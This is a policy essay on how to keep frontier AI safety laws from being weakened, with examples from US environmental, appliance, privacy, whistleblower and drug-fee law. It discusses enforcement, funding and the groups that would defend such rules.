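A legislature can attach a consequence to a missed deadline. In 1984 Congress, which had lost patience with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), amended the hazardous-waste law to stop companies from burying untreated waste. The EPA had to set treatment standards for every waste on its list, in groups, by fixed dates. If it had no standard for a waste by 8 May 1990, companies couldn't put that waste in the ground at all.

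The ban gave industry a reason to want the rules finished, because a company whose waste had no standard would have had nowhere to put it. The EPA completed the last group of rules on time, though it gave companies longer to comply where there weren't enough treatment plants.

In the same amendments, Congress set a six-month deadline for wastes that the EPA listed later, but no automatic ban. The EPA fell behind on these wastes, and an environmental group had to sue to get a timetable. Other factors, such as a shortage of staff, may have contributed to the delay, but the lack of an automatic ban probably explains much of it.

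An AI law could require developers to get an independent auditor's approval before releasing any new frontier model if the regulator hasn't published its testing standards by a certain date. Developers would then lobby for the standards to arrive on time. The bill for National Security Agency reviews does the opposite by letting a developer go ahead if the agency misses its deadline.

The default that applies until the regulator finishes its work has to be burdensome but bearable. Congress would probably suspend it within weeks if it stopped every release in the country, but developers would be happy to leave the regulator's work unfinished if the default required only a short report.

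### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law or regulation expire on a set date unless somebody renews it, which favors whoever benefits from its expiry. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to put sunset dates in their energy regulations. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a rule under which 21 sets of regulations would have expired after a year unless the department acted to keep them. The National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the rule in July after critical comments, but a nearly identical proposal is still pending.

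If an AI requirement had a sunset clause, developers could get rid of it by blocking a vote to renew it, which is much easier in Congress than winning a vote to repeal it.

A sunset on preemption has the reverse effect. If Congress had passed the draft Great American AI Act in 2026, its freeze on state laws would have ended in December 2029, and states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that the date was a "forcing function". She wanted to avoid a repeat of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post, which Congress never had to re-examine.

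Laws with sunset clauses don't always expire, however. The tax cuts Congress passed in 2001 were due to expire after 2010, but Congress extended them and then made most of them permanent. Companies that had built their business around a single federal rule would press for a similar extension.

### A faster route for tightening

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, makes it easier to tighten a limit than to negotiate a new one. At first it required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and the member countries can then adjust the limits for any chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limit binds every member,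 even those that voted against it, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

In 1990 the members agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. The treaty doesn't strictly forbid them to loosen a limit by the same procedure, but they have used it almost entirely to tighten limits. They have always decided by consensus, so the voting rule may have mattered mostly as a threat.

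A similar AI law would let the regulator add a test or lower a threshold within months on the advice of an expert panel, but would require a full public procedure to loosen any requirement. The Department of Energy proposed the reverse for appliances in July 2026. Each tightening of the CFC rules was easier to accept because chemical companies had found affordable substitutes. AI developers may have no comparable substitute for a dangerous capability that customers want.

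### Laws that voters pass

In California, the legislature can't amend or repeal a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it. The legislature can't give a law this protection by itself. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* counts 19 other states where citizens can enact laws directly. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only California could use this protection, because New York has no initiative process and Illinois allows initiatives only on a very narrow subject.

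California's privacy law limits how legislators can amend it. In 2018 the legislature passed a privacy act to persuade a wealthy campaigner, Alastair Mactaggart, to withdraw a ballot initiative. Industry groups then pressed for amendments, so Mactaggart took a stronger version to the voters, who approved it in 2020 with 56% of the vote. The legislature may amend that version by a simple majority, but only in ways that are consistent with the law's purpose and further it.

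This clause blocks amendments that would weaken the law but allows ones that improve it. In 2026, for example, the legislature extended people's right to have a business delete their data so that it also covers data the business got from someone else, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Courts have also enforced such clauses. In 1988, California's voters passed a law on insurance prices that allowed the legislature to amend it only to further the law's purposes. Two years later, the legislature exempted one type of insurance from much of the law. In *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the state's supreme court struck down the exemption because it did not further those purposes.

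Companies can also use this protection. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reports that Uber, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million in 2020 on an initiative that exempted them from giving their drivers full employment benefits. The legislature can amend that law only with a seven-eighths majority in each house.

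AI companies came close to using a ballot initiative in 2026. In late 2025, the children's group Common Sense Media proposed one on chatbots and young people, and OpenAI proposed a rival that largely copied existing law. In January, the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required age checks and independent child-safety audits. LAist reports that any later change would have needed a two-thirds vote in the legislature, and quotes a critic who feared this would keep the state from responding to new dangers. Common Cause (2026) and other groups complained to legislators that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections.

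The rules California adopted that September came through the legislature. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a statute with age verification, parental controls and liability for companies that don't take reasonable measures against harmful outputs. A simple majority can strengthen or weaken Adam's Law next year.

For frontier AI, the Californian privacy clause would be a better model than a two-thirds rule. A supermajority requirement makes a law as hard to strengthen as to weaken, which is dangerous when nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years. The privacy clause restricts only changes that weaken the law, though a judge may have to decide whether a particular change does so.

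### Federal floors

Congress can override any state law on a subject it has power to regulate, including one that voters passed. A federal floor avoids this by setting a minimum and letting states require more, as the federal minimum wage does. Congress raised that wage to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and still hadn't changed it in 2025, when California's was $16.50. Federal inaction mattered much less in states that had set a higher minimum.

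The appliance law is closer to a ceiling than a floor, because federal standards generally displace state ones. If the federal government weakens a standard, states mostly can't make up for it, so the anti-backsliding clause matters more than it would if states could set stricter standards. If Congress ever displaces the state AI laws, it should at least accept a similar clause in return.

All three main federal AI bills of December 2026 would set minimum standards that states could exceed, though a later Congress could amend any of them to bar stricter state rules. Until then, a company that persuaded a federal regulator to relax a rule would still have to comply with state law in California, New York and Illinois.

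### A sample clause for frontier AI

A federal law could combine several of these devices in plain language:

1. The regulator may change a safety rule for frontier developers only if the new rule protects the public at least as well as the old one. This limit applies from the day the regulator publishes a rule.
2. A change to a definition, a threshold or a start date counts as a change to the rule.
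3. If the regulator misses a deadline for writing a rule, no developer may release a new frontier model without an independent auditor's approval until the rule is ready.
4. States may set stricter rules.
5. Congress will not vote on a bill to weaken this act until an independent office has published an assessment of the risks and 90 days have passed.

The table tests the clause against a higher revenue threshold, a delay and a repeal.

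| Attack | If the regulator tries it | If Congress tries it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the revenue threshold from $500 million to $2.5 billion | Unlawful, unless the regulator can show that exempting the smaller companies adds no risk | Lawful; stricter state thresholds still apply |
| Postpone a rule by a year | Unlawful once the regulator has published it; before that, the audit default applies | Lawful; state deadlines still apply |
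| Repeal the act | Impossible, because a regulator can't repeal a statute | Lawful; state laws survive unless Congress also overrides them |

The second part exists because of the appliance rollback. Without this part, a regulator that couldn't relax the rules for large frontier developers might narrow the definition of those developers, for example by no longer counting the revenue of affiliates.

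The fifth part is the weakest, because a later Congress could pass a bill that ignores the 90 days, and courts would treat the newer law as valid. But Congress would have to skip the assessment openly, which would give opponents and journalists something specific to object to. Had such a rule applied to banks in 2018, Congress might still have raised the threshold, but somebody would have had to publish an estimate of what might happen if a bank like Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly under lighter supervision.

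A state could replace the fifth part with much stronger protection by having voters pass the law. In California, the right-hand column would then change from "lawful" to "unlawful without another popular vote" for the state legislature, but would stay the same for Congress.

The clause doesn't stop a regulator from leaving all the rules in place but no longer enforcing them, as the energy department announced it would do for some water heaters. It also can't stop dangerous models from falling below the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient.

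### When a fixed rule goes stale

The main objection to all these clauses is that AI changes too fast for them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators and outside parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and making the requirements more specific as knowledge improves.

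A regulator can also make a rule too strict by mistake. In 2016 the energy department estimated that the most efficient option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units of energy over 30 years. In 2021 it cut the estimate by about a third, to 0.25. Forecasts about AI will probably be much less accurate than forecasts about pumps. If a regulator can't undo a mistake, it may hesitate to set strict standards, and companies will fight each one harder.

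Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) argues the opposite, that companies have more reason to look for cheaper ways to meet a standard if they know they can't lobby the regulator to lower it. This seems right for AI too, where a developer could have its engineers develop faster safety tests instead of paying lobbyists to get testing requirements abolished.

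Congress could permit loosening only for good reasons, but it would need to write the exceptions carefully. The House passed a bill in February 2026 that would let the energy department revoke a standard after a petition and a four-part test. A Senate bill from Mike Lee would allow a weaker standard on "clear and convincing evidence" that it is necessary. That test is demanding, but the bill's acceptable reasons include preventing an influx of foreign competitors. A similar exception in an AI law would defeat the restriction, because American developers already argue that strict requirements help China.

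It is better to protect the goal and the level of safety, and let the regulator update the methods. For instance, the statute could require that a released model give amateurs no meaningful help in making a pathogen, and that someone independent of the developer check this before release. The regulator would choose the tests and could replace them every few months. If a legislature had locked in the quick biology tests of 2023, developers would still be running them, even though Anthropic found that their results no longer show whether a model is dangerous.

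A legislature can safely lock in the exact wording of requirements that hardly age. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will make as much sense in 2035 as it does now, and so will an auditor's right to see unredacted documents and a ban on audit fees that depend on the result.

For tests, though, someone has to judge whether a new method is as strict as the old one. An air conditioner's efficiency is a single number, so a standard of 12 is clearly weaker than one of 13. Even air pollution limits can be harder to compare. The Clean Air Act also has an anti-backsliding provision, and in 1997 the EPA began to replace a limit on ozone averaged over one hour with a limit averaged over eight. The two couldn't be compared directly, so the agency had to decide which of the old safeguards to keep. Twelve years after the change, the D.C. Circuit (2009) found that the agency had arbitrarily dropped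 one of them and violated the provision.

AI tests will produce harder cases. Suppose a regulator has 20 models that it knows can carry out serious cyberattacks. The old test identifies 16 of them. A new test takes half the time and identifies 18, but misses two that the old test caught. The new test is stricter if judged by the total, but weaker on those two models. If they resemble the models that developers are about to release, switching tests would be a mistake.

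The regulator could run both tests side by side for six months and keep the old one until the new one had been shown to work. This would catch the two missed models but add work for evaluators, who are already scarce. It would not help with dangers that neither test was designed to find. A broader protected goal covers more of these new dangers, but it also makes it easier for a sympathetic regulator to approve a weak test as good enough.

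## Enforcers, funding and supporters that keep a requirement alive

A government can stop applying a law without changing its text. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, halted much of its work. Its acting director told staff in February to stop almost everything they were doing, and the bureau dropped several lawsuits, including one in which it had accused the bank Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest.

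Others could still take Capital One to court. Congress had given state attorneys general the power to enforce federal consumer-finance law, and New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts in May. Savers already had a class action under way. If an AI law has only one enforcer, nobody else can enforce it when that enforcer doesn't act.

### Spare enforcers

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* applies the engineering idea of graceful degradation to AI law. A system designed this way keeps working when one part fails, as an aeroplane can still land after losing an engine. American AI policy has relied on the executive branch for expertise, rules and oversight under both Biden and Trump, so it has no backup. The article argues that legislators should expect unfriendly officials to run the executive branch some of the time, and should spread power among Congress, the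 courts and the states.

The value of a second enforcer depends on whether it can act alone. Suppose each enforcer has a 50% chance of penalising a breach, and a developer gains $50 million by skipping a requirement.

| Arrangement | Chance of a penalty | Fine needed to deter | If one enforcer stops work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | 50% | $100 million | No fine deters |
| Two, and both must act | 25% | $200 million | No fine deters |
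| Two, and either can act | 75% | $67 million | $100 million deters |

The figures hold only if the two act independently. If both answer to the same governor or rely on the same evidence, the second adds less.

New York has two enforcers that partly depend on each other. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register, but only the attorney general can seek the $1 million and $3 million penalties, and only from large developers. The office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, but doesn't have to pass them on. Without them, the attorney general would have to build a case from public documents and informants.

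California's attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can all enforce the state's Unfair Competition Law, which the state used to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Only the attorney general can enforce the state's frontier AI act.

Asterisk's article acknowledges that divided authority can slow a good administration as well as a bad one. Companies could also face two penalties for one breach. A legislature can limit the total penalty and still let the second enforcer act when the first does nothing.

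### A route to court for whistleblowers

Employees are often the first to learn that a developer is ignoring its own safety plan. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law offered him little help, because most protections for private employees cover reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous model may not break any law.

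Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a bill to change this in May 2025. Under the text of U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a case would go through these steps:

1. A current or former employee or contractor reports a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief is enough.
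2. The report goes to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the authority to act.
3. If the employer retaliates, the worker complains to the Labor Department.
4. If the department hasn't issued a final decision after 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court and have a jury trial, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith.
5. A worker who wins gets the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

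No contract could waive these rights, so a company couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration. The Labor Department would follow the procedure of an existing law for airline workers. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

The 180-day limit keeps a hostile department from delaying a case indefinitely. Asterisk's article notes that the department could get around this by rushing out a badly reasoned rejection on day 179. The worker could appeal, but appeals courts usually defer to an agency's findings of fact. Congress could fix this by letting workers start again before a jury after any rejection.

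The bill has other gaps. The airline procedure gives workers only 90 days to complain to the department, and the bill's six-year limit for lawsuits doesn't seem to help anyone who misses that deadline. The bill doesn't protect workers who go to a journalist. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points out that it also pays no rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, gives informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Double back pay might not be enough for an engineer with millions in unvested shares.

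The bill would still improve on California's law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, that law protects warnings about a danger only if the danger is large enough to count as catastrophic. An employee who noticed a weak test environment before the Hugging Face attack might not have been protected for reporting it.

In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but Legal 500 described it as still pending in November. Unless Congress acts within weeks, that bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

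### Attorneys general or private lawsuits

Attorneys general can choose the cases that matter most, drop weak ones and interpret a law consistently. But in each state one official makes these decisions, with a limited staff and an election to consider. In November 2026 Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues, so companies in those states may face quite different enforcement priorities in January under the same laws.

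Laws on facial recognition and fingerprints are a fair comparison. Texas has had a law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The first lawsuit came in 2022, and Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle it two years later. Illinois passed its law in 2008 and lets individuals sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. They have brought more than a thousand cases, including one that Facebook settled for $650 million.

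Illinois enforced its law much more regularly, but the lawsuits also show why critics dislike private enforcement. Many targeted ordinary employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Companies facing such sums may settle even a weak claim, and the lawyers take a large share. Heavy private enforcement helped opponents get the law weakened in 2024, when the legislature responded by limiting each person to one payment.

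Requirements for frontier AI are harder to enforce through private lawsuits. A missing risk assessment doesn't injure anyone in particular, and federal courts generally refuse to hear a case without a concrete injury. Developers would also write vaguer safety frameworks if any customer could sue them for departing from one.

These are good reasons to leave paperwork duties to public enforcers, but not to stop people from suing when a breach has hurt them. Industry groups seem to value a complete ban on private lawsuits. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes broad industry support for two Republican privacy bills, one of which leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general and allows no private lawsuits. Consumer groups objected to that limit. For AI, a legislature could let injured people claim damages and let anyone ask a court to order a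 missing report without seeking damages. Lawyers would have little to profit from in the second kind of lawsuit, but it would make it harder for a passive attorney general to leave the law unused.

### Who pays the regulator

New York's office has a fairly secure income because large developers must pay shares of its full operating costs, so its funding can grow with its workload. Unlike the Californian office, it can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the New York office's parent department has been a leading enforcer of cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. The office therefore starts with colleagues who have done similar work.

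The federal testing centre, CAISI, relies on Congress's yearly spending bills for funding. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the 2026 package guaranteed at least $55 million for AI measurement at CAISI's parent institute, NIST, but allowed up to $10 million for CAISI. Because the CAISI figure is a maximum, an administration that disliked the centre's findings could spend less.

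The Office of Technology Assessment shows how such a body can disappear. Congress set it up in 1972, under a board split evenly between the parties, to give members their own scientific advice. It produced about 750 reports on subjects from missile defence to genetic testing. In 1995 a new Republican majority looking for savings in Congress's own budget cut off the office's funding, roughly $20 million a year. Congress has never repealed the statute that created the office.

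Congress has since rebuilt part of that capacity in its audit office, the GAO, but its own staff still struggle to examine AI firsthand. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026) reports that Senate staff may use three AI chat services but not agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The restriction is sensible for security, since an agent could leak confidential files, but it means that a Senate aide drafting a rule for agents may have to take a lobbyist's word for what they do.

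Asterisk's article recommends reviving the technology office and creating a network of experts, based at the FTC, to help state attorneys general and courts. The FTC seems a poor choice. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, so experts there would depend on the executive branch, which the plan is meant to guard against. A body run jointly by the states would be safer.

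Secure funding doesn't guarantee enforcement either. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its funds from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget process. In 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request the next payment, and Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half.

### Do fees make a regulator dependent?

The best evidence comes from drug regulation. Since 1992 pharmaceutical companies have paid fees to the FDA, which now cover about two-thirds of its work on human medicines. In return the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. The extra staff funded by the fees sped up approvals. According to the GAO, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

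The deadlines may have made approved drugs less safe. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to need serious new warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data, but Carpenter and others later found a similar pattern. The fees also influenced what the agency worked on, because for the first ten years it couldn't spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale.

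These problems come from the renewal process as well as the payments. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Companies can therefore regularly ask for faster reviews, while the agency needs the renewal to pay its staff.

New York avoids most of this because its fees don't expire, don't commit the department to deadlines in return, and don't depend on it approving anything. The law lets the department decide how to calculate each developer's share. A fixed formula based on revenue would leave one less thing to bargain over.

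*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering an AI watchdog closer to industry control, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers fund that private body, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version could pay competitive salaries, but without a strong public agency above it, developers would fund and advise their own inspector.

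### Reforms that create their own defenders

Legal powers and money last longer when somebody would fight to keep them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined why some major American reforms survive and others fail after the publicity fades. He found that passing the law does little by itself to make a reform last. A reform lasts if it changes who benefits, breaks up the groups that profited from the old arrangement, and leads organisations to invest on the assumption that it will stay.

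Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge. Congress phased out those powers and closed the board at the end of 1984. New airlines entered with low fares, and large airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Several older airlines that had been comfortable under fixed fares went bankrupt. Within a few years, the businesses that might have lobbied for the old system had adapted or disappeared.

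The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28% and paid for this by abolishing many special tax breaks, but the reform eroded. The gains were spread over millions of taxpayers who had little reason to organise, while every industry still wanted its own exemption. The congressional committees that grant tax breaks kept all their power. New breaks accumulated, and by 1993 the top rate had risen to 39.6%.

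Patashnik studied a few selected cases, so the theory is better for suggesting what to examine than for predicting what will happen. Airline deregulation is also a less apt comparison because it removed rules, while an AI law adds them. The 1990 scheme for trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide, another of the book's successes, is closer to an AI law. It gave power companies valuable permits and a return on cleaner equipment.

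Binding AI requirements could create several groups of defenders, though each would probably protect only part of a law.

| Group | What it gains | What it would defend | What it might give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Yearly fees | The duty to hire an auditor | Strict standards that drive clients away |
| Insurers | Data for setting premiums | Incident reports and access to audits | Public access to the same data |
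| Business customers | Less checking of their own | Release reports | Anything that delays a product |
| Compliant developers | Rivals bear the same costs | Duties they already meet | Higher fines and new duties |

The history of company audits suggests that auditors can help keep a requirement alive, though not necessarily for every company. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 law required outside audits of public companies' financial controls. Audit firms and investors wanted to keep the rule for everyone, but small companies complained about the cost. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted them and left the requirement in place for large companies. Frontier AI laws already exempt small developers from their heavier duties, so these laws start without that group of opponents.

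Groups that depend on a requirement form only after it takes effect. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and until then few firms will have staff or income that depend on them, so the audit rule will be vulnerable in 2027. A legislature could shorten the vulnerable period by starting with one trial audit per developer.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Large developers may defend a rule because it hurts their competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He accused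 such companies of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains how this can happen even if safety campaigners are sincere. Economists call the explanation "Bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that gained from bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists who disapproved of drink and the bootleggers who sold it illegally. Campaigners supply the moral case for a rule, and established companies support it because smaller rivals will find it harder to afford.

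As a share of revenue, a $1 million audit costs a company with $500 million in revenue 40 times as much as it costs the hypothetical developer. But the Illinois law doesn't require companies with less than $500 million in revenue to buy an audit, so it spares most new entrants. The threshold does give a growing company a reason to stay just below it. A legislature could weaken that incentive by phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion in revenue.

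The charge is therefore weak against the existing state laws, stronger against a licence that every developer needs before training a model, and strongest against an agreement among leading developers to slow down together. Companies that agree to release fewer improvements might be protecting the public, their prices or both. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, complained that a few "commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, but he has a point that other developers would have no say in the rules.

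There is little sign so far that regulation has closed the market. A month before his warning, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction.

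Companies may also support a bill for reasons other than its safety duties. Hendrix lists two technology trade groups among the supporters of the Great American AI Act, which would have required audits but also frozen state laws on AI development. A better test of their commitment to audits would be whether they backed the same requirement without the freeze.

R Street prefers private standards from competing bodies that lose business if users stop trusting them. This could work for product quality, which users notice. It is much less convincing for preventing a pandemic or a cyberattack, because most victims would never have chosen the standard or the product. Public rules with exemptions for small developers, and an antitrust waiver limited to sharing safety findings, would answer most of Ferguson's objection.

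### What public support can protect

In a 2026 Annenberg survey quoted by Hendrix, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. That makes openly repealing a safety law risky for politicians in either party.

Public support protects a law's definitions and deadlines much less than it protects the law as a whole. Few voters know what counts as a critical safety incident, and pollsters don't ask them about it. When New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, the governor could still tell voters that she had signed an AI safety law.

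Data centres show the same problem on a subject that voters understand better. About six in ten Americans support limiting the number of new ones, and a majority are very worried about their effect on electricity prices or local water. Public pressure produced a bill that addressed these worries but imposed hardly any obligation. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) explains that it required utility regulators only to *consider* charging large users for the grid upgrades they need. The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3, but Senate Democrats called it optional and blocked it in September 2026, when it fell short of the 60 votes needed, 57 to 43.

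Broad agreement also tends to favour the milder parts of a law. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told a conference that large developers and safety campaigners already support disclosure and outside audits. He was probably right that these measures could pass quickly. Limits on what a developer may release lack such agreement and need more determined defenders.

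Congressional committees could do some of that work, because they can demand documents and ask officials under oath why they haven't enforced a rule. Democrats have promised many such investigations when they take control in January. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Without such a panel, responsibility for AI would stay divided among committees that each have other work, and a narrow change to a frontier AI law could easily pass without anyone in Congress feeling responsible for stopping it.
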